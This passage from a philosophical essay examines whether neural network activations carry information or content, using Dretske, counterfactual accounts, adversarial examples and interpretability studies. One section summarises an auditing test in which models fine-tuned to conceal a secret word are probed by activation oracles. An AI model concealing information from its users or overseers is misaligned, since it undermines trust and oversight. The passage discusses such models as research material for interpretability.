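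The hallway light raises a more serious problem for (S*) than the one about English. A unit that works like the light is on when two input bits, a and b, are equal. A fair coin toss sets each bit, and this time both are 1. Changing either bit alone would turn the unit off. By (S*), the unit's being on therefore carries the information that a is 1, that b is 1 and that both are. But the unit is on just as often when both bits are 0. So P(a = 1 | on) is 0.5, the same as P(a = 1), and the mutual information between a and the unit is zero.

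Someone who saw only that the unit was on would learn nothing about a. (S*) therefore identifies what a signal depends on in a particular case, which can differ completely from what anyone could learn from the signal. A defender can correctly reply that someone who already knew b could work out a, but this relies on a receiver's background knowledge, which Cohen and Meskin want to do without.

### "Cow" without "animal"

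Being a cow entails being an animal, so on Dretske's definition a signal that carries the information that there is a cow also carries the information that there is an animal. (S*) does not guarantee this.

In the example of the cow in the meadow, the closest photograph without a cow might show a horse, which turns the unit off. The closest photograph without any animal might show a life-size statue of a cow in the same meadow, which turns the unit on. The unit would then carry the information that there is a cow but not that there is an animal.

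The example works only if the horse is a closer possibility than the statue. The statue is also not a cow, so if it were closer, the unit would not carry "cow" either. There is some reason to think the horse is closer, since farmers often keep both horses and cows but seldom put statues in their meadows. The logic is the same as in the athlete example. "There is no animal" is a stronger supposition than "there is no cow", and strengthening the "if" clause of a true counterfactual can make it false.

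The same result appears in the theory of knowledge. Dretske argued in 1970 that a visitor to a zoo can know that the animals in a pen are zebras without knowing that they are not mules painted to look like zebras. Robert Nozick's 1981 account, on which a person knows p only if they would not believe p if it were false, has similar consequences. Some philosophers accept these consequences for knowledge, but they are harder to accept for information, because a researcher who takes a unit to mean "cow" will naturally conclude that the photograph shows an animal.

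The result also undermines Dretske's rule of taking the outermost shell as the content. If carrying "cow" does not ensure carrying "animal", the weaker facts are no longer always nested inside the stronger ones, so a defender of (S*) needs another rule for picking out a content.

### Chains and back-up causes

Dretske's Xerox principle, by which information passes along a chain of signals, fails for a related reason. On (S*), it would require counterfactuals to be transitive, and they are not. Stalnaker's example is J. Edgar Hoover, the patriotic head of the FBI. If he had been born a Russian, he would have been a communist. If he had been a communist, he would have been a traitor to his country. But if he had been born a Russian, he would not have been a traitor.

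A network with three units shows the same failure. Unit U responds to cows' heads, and unit W responds to manes. Unit V, in the next layer, is on whenever U or W is on. In our photograph, U and V are on and W is off.

- If there had been no cow, there would have been a horse, and U would have been off.
- If U had been off, it would have been because the cow had turned its head away, and V would have been off too.
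- If there had been no cow, the horse's mane would have turned W on, and so V would still have been on.

V carries the information that U is on, and U carries the information that there is a cow, but V does not carry the information that there is a cow. This failure depends on the second route through W. If V received input only from U and were on only when U was, V would also carry the information that there is a cow. But units in real networks usually receive input from many others.

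W is a back-up cause here, which would turn V on if U did not. In an example from Cohen and Meskin, a thermometer reads 70°F because the room is at 70°F, but an angel would have set it to 70°F if the room had been at any other temperature. (S*) implies that the reading carries no information about the room's temperature. Cohen and Meskin accept this, and add that the reading might still carry the disjunctive information that the room is at 70°F or an angel set the thermometer. They also think that Dretske's definition has the same implication, because no law prevents the thermometer from reading 70°F in a colder room.

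Back-up causes are a much bigger problem for counterfactual theories of causation than for counterfactual theories of information, since the room's temperature plainly did cause the reading. In *Pre-emption cases may support, not undermine, the counterfactual theory of causation*, Northcott (2021) reports that almost everyone takes such cases to refute the simple version of that theory, though he defends a contrastive version. A counterfactual theory of information implies that the reading carries no information about the temperature, which seems right because the thermometer would read 70°F whatever the temperature was.

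The counterfactual account is harder to accept for photographs. If we apply (S*) to the scene instead of the image, the information a unit carries can depend on something that left no trace in the input. For example, the cow might completely hide a horse that would turn the unit on if the cow were not in the way. Without the cow, the camera would have caught the horse, so the unit does not carry the information that there is a cow. Yet the photograph could be identical, pixel for pixel, to one taken with no horse there, and every activation in the network would then be identical too.

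### Which input is closest?

All these verdicts depend on which alternative counts as closest. Philosophers have argued about closeness for decades, and in a network it can be interpreted in at least three ways.

On one interpretation, the nearest image without a cow is the one that requires the smallest change to the pixels. This is at least precise, because a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, and if each has 256 possible values, the number of possible images is finite, so some image without a cow must be nearest. But that image will be the original picture, altered just enough that it no longer quite counts as showing a cow, rather than a picture of a horse. Lewis noticed something similar about a one-inch line. If it were longer than an inch, the most similar case would seem to be one where it is only slightly longer. A unit that responds to cows will probably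 also respond to an image that is nearly of a cow, so on this interpretation it would carry hardly any information about cows.

The smallest change could also mean the smallest change in meaning, which replaces the cow with a horse and keeps the pose, the meadow and the weather. The swap test relied on this interpretation. It requires a judgement about which differences matter, and overall resemblance is a poor guide. It seems true that if Nixon had pressed the nuclear button, there would have been a nuclear war. But Kit Fine objected to Lewis in 1975 that a world where Nixon presses the button and a short circuit prevents the war is far more like ours than a world where the war happens. Lewis responded in 1979 by giving priority to respecting the laws of nature and matching the actual facts over large regions, and little or no weight to approximate similarity in the outcome. For our photograph,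 this suggests that the horse should cast a horse's shadow, even though keeping the cow's shadow would change fewer pixels.

Causal models offer a more definite procedure. In the interventionist semantics that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, one sets a variable to a new value, cuts its links to its own causes, and recalculates whatever depends on it. Software that renders pictures from a description of a scene can do this. The researcher changes "cow" to "horse" and the program redraws the animal and its shadow. The researcher must still choose which features the description sets separately. If coat colour is a separate setting, a brown cow becomes a brown horse. If it depends on the species, the horse may be grey, and a unit that responds to brown hides will give a different result.

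The third interpretation takes the closest alternative to be the most probable one in the training data. Of the 800 photographs without a cow, 600 show neither animal, and the unit is off for all of those. On this interpretation, the unit carries "cow" in all 180 cases, including the 18 where a horse in the same pose would have kept it on. If we instead count all 800 photographs, the unit is off for 780 of them, a probability of 0.975. Some philosophers hold that a counterfactual is true if the relevant chance is high enough, while Alan Hájek requires a chance of 1, which would make the counterfactual about the unit false for every cow. Accepting a chance below 1 brings back the problem with conjunctions that Dretske found in thresholds.

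The 0.975 is P(off | no cow), whereas Dretske used P(cow | on). At the riding stable, the unit is off for 951 of the 990 photographs without a cow, so P(off | no cow) is 0.96, even though P(cow | on) is only 0.19. P(off | no cow) doesn't depend on how common cows are, but it does depend on the mix of other things in the collection. So on this interpretation we again have to say which collection we are counting, whereas on the pixel and meaning interpretations the training distribution affects what a unit carries only by having shaped the weights.

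### Editing the inputs of trained networks

Text makes closeness easier to handle, because changing one word or letter can change a single grammatical property. Linguists call two sentences that differ in this way a minimal pair. *The Emergence of Number and Syntax Units in LSTM Language Models* (Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2019) used sentences such as "The boy near the car greets the guy" to study a network that reads one word at a time, varying whether each of the first two nouns was singular or plural. Two of the network's 1,300 hidden units kept track of the subject's number until the verb arrived, one for singular subjects and one for plural subjects. Changing "boy" to "boys" changed their activity, but changing "car" to "cars" had little effect on the number they stored. By (S*), their state just before the verb carries the information that the subject is singular, or that it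 is plural, but does not carry the number of the noun in between.

Whole reviews have no such obvious neighbour, so Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2020), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, asked people to write one. Each person edited a film review to make it negative if it was positive, or positive if it was negative, without unnecessary changes. A network trained on the original reviews classified 79.3% of new originals correctly but only 55.7% of their edited versions. BERT classified 87.4% and 82.2% correctly.

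These percentages put limits on how often the outputs carried information about the reviews' sentiment in the sense of (S*), if we take the edited review as the closest alternative. An output carries that information only if the network classifies both reviews in the pair correctly. The first network got both right for at least 35% of the pairs (79.3 + 55.7 − 100 = 35) and at most 55.7%. For BERT the range is 69.6% to 82.2%. Accuracy on ordinary reviews therefore overstates how often these outputs depended on the sentiment itself. The same calculation would work for the output of a probe on a hidden layer.

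With images, researchers have to decide which property of an object to change. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2019), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs Are Biased Towards Texture*, made pictures with the shape of one thing and the surface of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the surface, people chose the shape 96% of the time, while ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, chose it 22% of the time. Its output "cat" for an ordinary photograph may therefore carry the information that there is cat fur but not that there is a cat's shape. The swap test would not show this, because replacing the whole animal changes its shape and surface together.

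### Changes too small to see

Some edits change a network's output without visibly changing the picture. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) took a photograph that a classifier labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence and changed each pixel value by about one step on a 256-step scale. The classifier then labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

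They attribute this to the weighted sums inside the network, where many small changes can add up to a large one if they are chosen to match the weights. If someone raises each input xᵢ by a small amount ε where its weight wᵢ is positive, and lowers it by ε where wᵢ is negative, a unit's total rises by ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|). With 150,528 inputs, weights of size 0.01 and an ε of 0.007, the total rises by 10.5. Changes of the same size in random directions would mostly cancel and typically shift the total by only about 0.03.

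The altered panda does not count against the claim that "panda" carried information about pandas, because the picture still shows one, and (S*) concerns pictures that do not. The problem arises when we alter the alternatives in the same way. Suppose we judge closeness by how little the meaning changes, and replacing the cow with a horse turns the unit off. Many other images show the same horse in the same pose and look identical to people. If differences too small to see do not affect closeness, all these images are equally close to the original, so Lewis's rule requires the unit to be off for every one of them. Someone who knows the weights can probably find one that turns the unit on, and then the unit carries no information about the cow. The same argument would apply to almost any unit.

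The counterfactual account could keep its verdict by ignoring images that would practically never come from a camera. A random disturbance has almost no chance of producing the harmful pattern, so the account could require only that the unit be off in nearly all the tied cases. But to define "nearly all", it still needs a probability distribution over images.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, give a reason to think such patterns are more than noise. They made almost invisible changes to small photographs of animals and vehicles so that a trained network assigned each one to a randomly chosen class, then relabelled the photographs to match. To a person, most of the new labels were wrong. Yet a new network trained only on these photographs correctly classified 63.3% of ordinary, unaltered test photographs, compared with the 10%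 expected from guessing. The faint patterns must therefore also occur in ordinary photographs and indicate what those photographs show. If the cow unit responds to such a pattern, a horse photograph that contains the pattern will turn the unit on, and removing the pattern from a cow photograph may turn it off. By (S*), the unit may then carry the information that the pattern is present without carrying the information that there is a cow.

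## Can an activation have content if no one has beliefs about it?

The calculations for the cow unit left out k, the receiver's background knowledge in Dretske's definition of information. But if information always depends on a receiver's knowledge, an activation carries information only for someone with beliefs, and it is hard to see how it could have content of its own.

### The shell game

*Is Information Out There?* (van den Herik, 2013) retells the example that most clearly shows why Dretske includes k. A peanut is under one of four shells. One player already knows that shells 1 and 2 are empty. A second player knows only that the peanut is under one of the four. Both look under shell 3 and find nothing.

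| Probability that the peanut is under shell 4 | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| Before the look under shell 3 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| After it | 1 | 1/3 |
| log₂ of the ratio | 1 bit | 0.42 bits |

Only the first player's probability reaches 1, so by Dretske's definition the empty shell carries, for that player only, the information that the peanut is under shell 4. Dretske considered and rejected the alternative that even for the first player it carries only the information that shell 3 is empty. In the 1983 summary, he calls the reference to k a minor concession to how we think and talk about information. He gives an example from chess. If I already know that your knight can only be on one of two squares, because your own pieces occupy the others it could have reached, then learning that it is not on one gives me the information that it is on the other.

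Dretske denies that this makes information subjective. Once we fix k, it is a matter of fact which possibilities a signal rules out. The less the receiver knows, the more the signal has to rule out. The second player would need 2 bits to locate the peanut, while the first would need only 1.

### Replacing knowledge with earlier signals

Cohen and Meskin object that the concession makes Dretske's definition of knowledge circular, because he defines knowledge as belief caused by information, and information would now depend on what the receiver knows. They note that Dretske had made the same complaint about Kenneth Sayre's account of recognition. The circularity would be just as damaging for activations, because we would be explaining the content of one state by the content of others, namely those that make up the receiver's knowledge.

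Dretske's reply, which Demir also defends, is that we can eliminate k by applying the definition repeatedly. The first player knows that shells 1 and 2 are empty because of earlier signals. Those signals carried their information relative to a smaller k, which came from still earlier signals, and so on back to signals that required no prior knowledge. A blog post, The Informational Turn's *Some Offhand Commentary on Fred Dretske’s Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, suggests a neater version. We can treat successive looks under the shells as a single signal spread out over time. In this game,

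P(shell 4 | shells 1, 2 and 3 are empty) = 1,

and the formula mentions no one's knowledge. The two players differ because the whole of this signal reached the first player and only its last part reached the second.

Van den Herik doubts that the regress ends where Dretske needs it to. He cites William Alston, who found it far from obvious that all knowledge rests on signals of this basic kind, and Isaac Levi, who objected that Dretske never shows how the probability could be 1 even for these signals. The shell game supports these doubts. Three empty shells make shell 4 certain only if the peanut is under one of the shells and nobody has moved it. Both players assumed this, so it belongs in k as well. We could replace this assumption with further signals, such as a view of the table throughout the game, but those would rest on other assumptions.

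Cohen and Meskin add that removing k makes the theory independent of belief only if the probabilities are also independent of belief, which rules out interpreting them as degrees of belief.

The idea of a signal having reached someone also has a gap. Suppose the first player looked under shells 1 and 2 but has forgotten what was there. The same three signals arrived, yet this player is no better placed than the second. Earlier signals therefore matter only through the traces they leave in the receiver. In a person those traces are memories, which have content, whereas in a network they are numbers.

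### What the players learn and do

Cohen and Meskin's own definition, (S*), has no k, so under it shell 3's being empty carries the same information for both players. Whether it carries the information that the peanut is under shell 4 depends on where the peanut would have been otherwise. If the peanut would have been under shell 3, then shell 3's being empty carries that information. If it would have been under shell 1 or 2, shell 3 would have been empty anyway, so its being empty doesn't carry that information.

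Scarantino objects that neither verdict explains why the first player learns where the peanut is and can reach for shell 4, while the second can only guess. A theory of information ought to explain that difference, and a theory without k seems unable to. He also objects that Cohen and Meskin give no way to find out which alternative is closest, so we cannot tell which verdict is theirs.

They answer that the first player had received more information altogether. This player's knowledge depends on the earlier discovery about shells 1 and 2 as well as on the look under shell 3, so the last signal doesn't have to account for all of it. (S*) supports this answer if we take the signal to be that shells 1, 2 and 3 are all empty. If the peanut had not been under shell 4, it would have been under one of those three, whichever alternative is closest. The combined signal therefore carries the information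 that the peanut is under shell 4, and the complaint about closeness no longer matters.

Both sides can thus explain why one player reaches for shell 4. Scarantino says that the last signal carried more information for that player, while Cohen and Meskin say that the player had more signals. The second description is easier to use for a network, because a researcher can list exactly which states feed into any given unit without attributing knowledge to the unit.

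### What could play the part of k in a network?

The simplest choice is to keep k empty. Of the 200 photographs that turn the cow unit on, 180 show cows, whatever anyone thinks about them. Van den Herik, following James Moor, objects that an agent must know the probabilities of the possible signals to know a particular signal's content. A researcher does need to know those probabilities to find out what the unit carries, but it does not follow that what the unit carries depends on the researcher.

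If the probabilities are proportions in a definite collection of photographs, they meet Cohen and Meskin's condition. The engineers' beliefs affected which photographs went into the collection, but that does not make the proportions facts about beliefs. An engineer's beliefs also affect how long a bridge is, and the bridge's length is not a fact about beliefs.

Activations can carry less information when k, the receiver's background knowledge, is empty. The on state gives "cow" a probability of only 0.9, which falls short of the certainty required to carry that information. A language model's last-token activation identifies the exact prompt, so it carries only the prompt and whatever the prompt alone guarantees. If the prompt mentions a country without naming its currency, any information about the currency has to come from something other than the prompt.

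The later layers are another candidate. Dretske explicitly allows the receiver to be a computer, and within a network one layer can play this part for the layer before it. Suppose the cow unit's layer also contains a horse unit, which is on for all 200 horse photographs and for nothing else. The cow unit is on and the horse unit off for 180 photographs, and every one of them shows a cow. So

P(cow | cow unit on, horse unit off) = 180/180 = 1,

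while P(cow | horse unit off) = 200/800 = 0.25.

This is the shell game inside a network. For a unit in the next layer that receives input from both units, the cow unit's being on carries the information that there is a cow, provided the horse unit is off. For a unit that receives input from the cow unit alone, the probability of a cow is still 0.9. No beliefs are involved, because the wiring determines what each unit receives, and if we count the two units as one signal, we no longer need k. However, the cow unit on its own has no single informational content, so a researcher who asks what information it carries must also specify for which part of the network. Whether that part uses the combination is a separate question.

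The weights seem a better candidate for k, because they store the results of training. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes currently active attitudes from standing ones, such as a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France. He suggests that a network's activations would encode the active attitudes and its weights the standing ones. Two language models could have identical early layers but differ in their last few layers after further training on different documents, so that only one can complete "Mira grew up in" with "Lima". An early layer would produce the same activation for this prompt in both models. If the later weights count as k, that activation carries the information that Mira grew up in Lima in one model but not in the other, just as the information carried by the empty shell differed between the two players.

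If we say that the weights contain the knowledge that Mira grew up in Lima, we explain the content of activations by assuming that weights already have content. We can avoid this by treating the weights as a physical fact and asking how probable it is that Mira grew up in Lima, given that a network has both this activation and these weights. The weights depend on documents, which are sometimes false, so the probability will be below 1. The documents in turn depend on what their writers believed. Those beliefs are links in a causal chain from Lima to the weights, much as a witness's beliefs are a link between a crime and a police report. They explain why the weights correlate with where Mira grew up, but they are not part of the definition of the probability.

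The remaining option is whoever or whatever reads the activation from outside. A researcher who has heard that all the photographs come from a farm without horses can conclude that there is a cow when the unit is on, but a colleague who hasn't heard this cannot. If k is the researcher's knowledge, the account again requires someone with beliefs. The unit's content would also vary from reader to reader, and a network that ran with nobody watching would have no content of this kind. Fresco (2021), in *Objective information, intersubjectivity, and Popper's three worlds*, argues that information can depend on minds and still be objective, provided people agree on it. Agreement would stop the content from varying between competent researchers, but the content would still require researchers.

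A probe has no beliefs, but it too has something that plays the role of k. Its weights depend on labelled examples, and people label examples using what they already know, as Räz (2022) observes in *Emergence of Concepts in DNNs?*. A probe on the cow unit needs very little such knowledge, only that "on" goes with cows nine times in ten. The problem becomes serious when the probe is itself a large language model.

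### Models that describe activations in words

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions about another model's activations. Each oracle starts as a copy of the target model. Its prompt contains a question, such as whether a text is positive, and some placeholder tokens. After the oracle's second layer, the program adds an activation v from the target to the oracle's own activation h at a placeholder, rescaling v to the length of h:

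h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖.

The oracle then produces its answer as usual. It was trained on about a million examples of three kinds. In the first, the target had hidden instructions to act in a certain way, such as talking like a pirate, and the question was about the target's tone or behaviour. The second kind consisted of yes-or-no questions about a text. In the third, the oracle received 1 to 20 activations and had to predict up to 20 tokens that came just before or after them.

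The tests were quite unlike the training. One used 20 models that earlier researchers had fine-tuned to help a user guess a secret word without ever stating it. The oracle had to name the word using activations from prompts that did not contain it. It succeeded 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that relied on a model's internal states. Across four tasks, the best oracles matched or beat all such methods, and on three they matched or beat every method, including those that only prompt the model.

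A correct answer does not show where the information came from. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested earlier methods of this kind with questions such as what a country's currency is. The describing model received the target's activations for a text that mentioned the country. With Llama 3.1 8B in both roles, the better of two methods averaged 64% over six categories of question, and the model did equally well when given the text instead of the activations. With Ministral 8B, the average was 68% from the text and 61% from the activations.

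They then trained a separate model to reconstruct the text from the activations, and asked an ordinary copy of Llama the same questions, giving it only the reconstructed text. Its scores again averaged 64%. A describing model could therefore do equally well by recovering the text and answering from its own stored facts. As in the shell game, the activation rules out every country but one, and the describing model supplies the currency. In a further test, which used pairs of models that had learned different facts, the describing model often answered from its own stored facts when the target model had no answer stored.

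Knowing the facts is not enough, however. Li and colleagues also trained Ministral to describe activations from a single layer of Llama, and it scored between 0% and 20% on the six categories. Ministral averages 68% when it is given the text instead, so it had most of the facts but could not decode the activations. A reader therefore needs both knowledge of the source, such as that shells 1 and 2 are empty, and a grasp of how the signal depends on the source. Dretske's k covers only the knowledge of the source. The Informational Turn makes a similar distinction in proposing that smoke informs an agent about fire only if the agent has the information that smoke implies fire.

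Only the reader's knowledge of the facts threatens the tests. Every reader needs the code, but that doesn't make the reader the source of a letter's content. A reader who also knows the facts, however, can give the right answer even when the letter doesn't contain it. The secret-word test is valuable because the oracle lacks those facts. The word was in neither the prompt nor the oracle's training on activations, and the oracle was a version of the original model from before the fine-tuning that introduced the secret. So if it names the word more often than chance, the activations must have carried information about it. Another test is weaker because the target followed a secret instruction that appeared in its prompt in coded form, so an oracle that could reconstruct the prompt and decode it would need nothing else.

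*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) confirms that text reconstruction still makes oracles hard to evaluate. This is expected, since one of the three training tasks trains the oracle to work out neighbouring text. The paper's proposed improvements include better conversational training data and activations from several layers and positions.

Even a perfect oracle's description of an activation would not determine the activation's content. If the oracle answers "dollar" because it has recovered "United States" from the activation, the activation carries information about the currency for the oracle. Whether it also does so for the target model depends on what the target's later layers store about the currency, which may be a different fact or nothing.

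### Is covariation enough?

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin would reject most of the candidates for k, because they deny that there is any content for k to modify. In *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013), they argue that covariance does not constitute content. Tree rings vary with a tree's age, but they cannot be false, and Hutto and Myin hold that nothing has content unless it can be true or false. They conclude that perception and other basic forms of cognition do not involve content. They say that theories of information have not solved the hard problem of explaining how content arises in nature.

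The cow unit's response to horses has already shown that the principle is correct as a claim about information alone. It is still disputed whether anything short of a mind could supply what information lacks.

Van den Herik uses a thermostat to argue that it could not. A strip made of two metals bends when the room is cold, closes a circuit and turns on the heater. He says this description leaves nothing for information to explain. Suppose the metals change so that the strip still bends with the temperature but no longer closes the circuit when it should. The thermostat then fails even though the covariation remains, so the strip's physical properties, rather than the covariation, controlled the heater. In his view, a state gains content only when an agent recognises it as standing for something. One could similarly argue that the cow unit's output is a number that the next layer multiplies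 by a weight, and that cows have no part in the calculation.

This argument proves too much. Recognition is a physical process in a brain, and a complete account of the neurons involved would leave as little for content to explain as the account of the strip did. Either people's thoughts also lack content, or a complete physical account does not exclude content. Rupert (2018), in *Representation and mental representation*, gives a similar answer to the related objection that information is too common in nature to be what makes a state a representation. The role of a common ingredient depends on the larger system it is part of. Electrostatic forces are everywhere too, but no one infers that they contribute nothing distinctive to the copying of DNA into RNA.

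Rupert sets three conditions for a state that carries information to be a mental representation. It must belong to a system whose parts together account for intelligent behaviour. It must help guide behaviour towards whatever the correct theory of content says it represents. Its role must also depend on distinctively cognitive kinds of processing. For example, a state in someone's head that varies with the presence of an acquaintance called John might lead that person to say "Hi, John" when he walks in. The state can play this role even if nobody has any beliefs about it.

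Rupert's examples of distinctively cognitive processing include backpropagation of error, which is how networks learn, and his examples of intelligent behaviour include using language and producing proofs. States in a large language model therefore seem able to meet his conditions. It is less clear that the cow unit can, since its network only sorts photographs. Rupert leaves it to cognitive science to settle which behaviour counts as intelligent, so whether the cow unit could be a mental representation may depend on how that science develops.

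### Can a part have content if only the whole can believe?

Max Bennett and Peter Hacker have a different objection to attributing content to parts of a system. In *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003), they accuse neuroscientists of committing a "mereological fallacy" by describing parts of an animal in words that make sense only for the whole animal. They argue that people see, believe and decide but their brains do not, just as a clock keeps time but its spring does not. By this standard, it is nonsense to say that a hidden unit recognises cows. It may also be nonsense to say that the whole network does, if only living creatures, or things that behave like them, can recognise anything.

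Much of the objection concerns vocabulary, and researchers could accept that part without losing much. Philosophers use "subpersonal" for states and processes in the parts of a person, as opposed to what the person thinks or does. Rupert's example is the cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges. They help a person see a table, and so put a cup on it or bar the door with it, but no cell sees a table. He points out that Dretske put words like "say" and "tell" in quotation marks when he applied them to such states. To claim that the cow unit has the content "there is a cow" is to claim that its state is correct or incorrect depending on whether there is a cow. The unit doesn't need beliefs for that, since a road map can be incorrect without having any.

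But the map gets its content from the people who made it and use it. This suggests a stronger version of the objection, that parts and artefacts can have content only if they get it from whole agents. Sentences and maps fit this pattern, but the cow unit does not, because no one decided what it should stand for.

Researchers assign meanings to units after training, and Räz examines how. One method, network dissection, finds the region of an image that activates a unit most and matches it with a concept from a fixed list. In a network trained to recognise scenes, it found a unit for aeroplanes, which helped the network identify airfields and hangars. Räz sees two difficulties. First, the right concept may not be on the list, and then even the best match is wrong. Second, examples can fit more than one meaning, since a region that shows an aeroplane also shows a tube with wings, and people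 rely on prior knowledge to choose between them.

Räz adopts an undemanding view on which having a concept means having certain abilities and requires no mental states. He finds evidence that networks represent some relations between concepts, as when a unit for one kind of object contributes to recognising several kinds of scene. He calls our ability to identify the concepts severely limited, but he does not conclude that a network has concepts only once a person has interpreted it.

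A dispute about ancient scripts shows how easy it is to confuse the two claims. Luciano Floridi holds that Egyptian hieroglyphs had a meaning even while nobody could read them. Van den Herik replies that we could not have known this before the discovery of the Rosetta Stone, and that they might have been mere decoration. He mentions the *Codex Seraphinianus*, an illustrated encyclopedia of an imaginary world, whose script many people tried to decipher until its author announced that it meant nothing. These cases show that we can be wrong about whether something has meaning, but not that the hieroglyphs acquired their meaning when scholars deciphered them. They also don't help Floridi with activations, because the people who carved the hieroglyphs understood them, and nobody understands a hidden unit in that way.

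Chalmers offers a way to describe such states without first deciding whether networks have minds. Beliefs and desires are normally mental states, so attributing them to a network is controversial. He proposes "generalised propositional attitudes", a broader category that includes a mouse's map-like representation of places and does not require a mind. A thermostat plausibly represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of 70, without having beliefs or desires. What a state represents would depend on some mixture of the information it carries and how the system uses it. Chalmers accepts that a description of the algorithm might predict everything a system does, but he thinks it would still miss generalisations and would not explain why the system acted as it did.

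The proposal stipulates that beliefs are not needed, and Chalmers acknowledges that the exact conditions for having such an attitude still have to be worked out. Van den Herik would say that the thermostat only covaries with the temperature and does not represent it. Whether he is right depends on whether those conditions allow the thermostat to be wrong about the temperature, and not just broken.

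Chalmers also distinguishes a proposition from the attitude taken toward it, which the label "cow" doesn't specify. The same proposition can be the object of a belief, a goal or a supposition. Suppose a language model processes the sentence "Imagine there is a cow in the kitchen", and one of its activations has the content that there is a cow in the kitchen. If the kitchen is empty, that content is false, but the model has made no mistake, because the activation is part of a supposition. To show that a network has made an error, a researcher must therefore establish both what the activation represents and that the network treats that content as true.

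## Can an activation be wrong?

When a photograph of a horse activates the cow unit, a researcher may want to say that the network has mistaken the horse for a cow. That is true only if the unit has the content "there is a cow" when there is no cow. Neither of the two definitions of information can account for this false content by itself.

Dretske's 1981 definition requires a probability of 1, so if even one horse turns the unit on, the unit's activation does not carry the information that there is a cow. The counterfactual definition (S*) also excludes false information, even without Cohen and Meskin's restriction to events that actually occur. Suppose the unit is on and there is no cow. Then "if there were no cow, the unit would not have been on" is false, because its "if" clause is true and its main clause is false. Philosophers call this property factivity. If an activation's content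 were just the information it carries, no activation could be wrong.

Many philosophers regard the capacity to misrepresent as essential to representation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*. Its example is someone who glimpses crumpled paper blowing down a street and sees it as a cat. The crumpled paper is the target, which is what the state is supposed to represent on this occasion, "cat" is the content, and the error is the mismatch between them. When a network processes a photograph, the target is clearly the photograph, so the dispute is about the content.

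### "Cow" or "cow or horse"?

If a unit turns on for cows and also for 20 horses, its activations for the horses are errors under the label "cow" but not under "cow or horse". This is the disjunction problem, and it arises for any mistake, because we can always add whatever caused the mistake to the content. Under the simplest causal theory, a state represents whatever causes it, so we have to add that cause.

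Accuracy can't be the standard for what the unit's states mean, even if we count errors in the off state, because the unit makes no errors at all if "on" means that the image is in A, the set of images that turn it on. Accuracy does favor "cow" over "cow or horse". If "on" means "cow" and "off" means "no cow", the unit makes 40 errors in 1,000 photographs, because 20 horses turn it on and 20 cows leave it off. If "on" means "cow or horse" and "off" means "neither", it makes 200 errors, because 20 cows and 180 horses leave it off.

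The problem is harder with a different collection of photographs. Suppose all 200 cows stand on grass, no other photograph shows grass, and the unit turns on for exactly those 200. After training, the unit stays off for a cow on a beach and turns on for an empty meadow. It has made two mistakes if it means "cow" and none if it means "grass". As before, frequencies in the training data cannot separate cows from grass. Editing the photographs shows that the unit depends on grass, but someone who thinks it means "cow" can accept this and say it detects cows badly.

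### Fixing the content during training

Dretske's 1981 remedy was to fix a state's content during a learning period. While someone learns to recognise dogs, a teacher makes sure that an internal state occurs only when there is a dog, so the state acquires the content "dog". If a fox triggers the state after the learning period, the content is false.

Fodor (1984), in *Semantics, Wisconsin style*, objected that there is no principled line between learning and having learned. Children, for instance, mix correct and incorrect uses of a word for a long time. He also imagined a fox that sets off the state just after the learning period. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the same fox would have set it off just before the period ended, so we could equally say that the learner acquired the content "dog or fox". Replying that the teacher meant the learner to acquire "dog" would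 use the content of the teacher's thoughts to explain the content of the learner's.

The objection about the end of learning largely doesn't apply to a network, because training stops at a definite step and the weights then stay the same unless someone trains the network again. The objection about the fox is stronger for a network. Fodor had to imagine a fox during the learning period, but the 20 horses were in the training set, so by Dretske's standard the unit learned "cow or horse".

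This account still allows some errors. If a brown sofa turns the unit on after training, the content "cow or horse" is false. But if a similar sofa had been among the 1,000 photographs, the content would have been "cow or horse or sofa", and the same response would have been correct. So whether the response is an error depends on which photographs the engineers happened to include.

It is also unclear how much of training to count. The weights start at arbitrary values, so almost anything might have turned the unit on early in training. If we count that stage, the unit's content includes almost everything. If we count only the stage when the unit was working well, we need to know what it was supposed to be doing, which is the question we started with. This problem remains even if the network eventually labels every training photograph correctly. A hidden unit has no labels of its own to match,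 so it could keep responding to horses while later layers compensate.

Fodor's own solution, first published in 1987, was asymmetric dependence. On this account, foxes cause the state that means "dog" only because dogs do, whereas dogs would still cause it if foxes did not. In a network, one could test this by changing the weights. Cows and horses probably turn the unit on through many of the same weights, such as those that respond to brown hides. Removing those weights would stop both animals from turning it on, and removing weights that respond to horns might stop some cows, but not horses, from doing so. Neither result is the asymmetry that Fodor's account requires.

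Cows turn the unit on only through images in A, so the asymmetry between cows and images favours the wrong content, namely the images. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes the same difficulty for animals, whose internal states depend on dogs only through patterns on the retina and in the ear.

### When the wrong thing is the better trigger

On some accounts, a state represents whatever it depends on most strongly. These accounts do count the unit's responses to the 20 horses as errors, because it responds more dependably to cows. Artiga and Sebastián argue that these accounts still allow too few errors.

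Their example is the dronefly, a harmless insect that looks like a honeybee. Suppose a predator meets only these two insects, 40% of them bees and 60% droneflies, and one of its internal states occurs for 60% of each. Intuitively, the state represents bees and is wrong most of the time it occurs. But on Usher's account, a state represents bees only if nothing else sets it off as dependably, and here droneflies do. If bees evolved to look less like droneflies, droneflies would set it off more dependably than bees. The account would then imply that the state represents droneflies, which would leave unexplained why the predator avoids harmless food.

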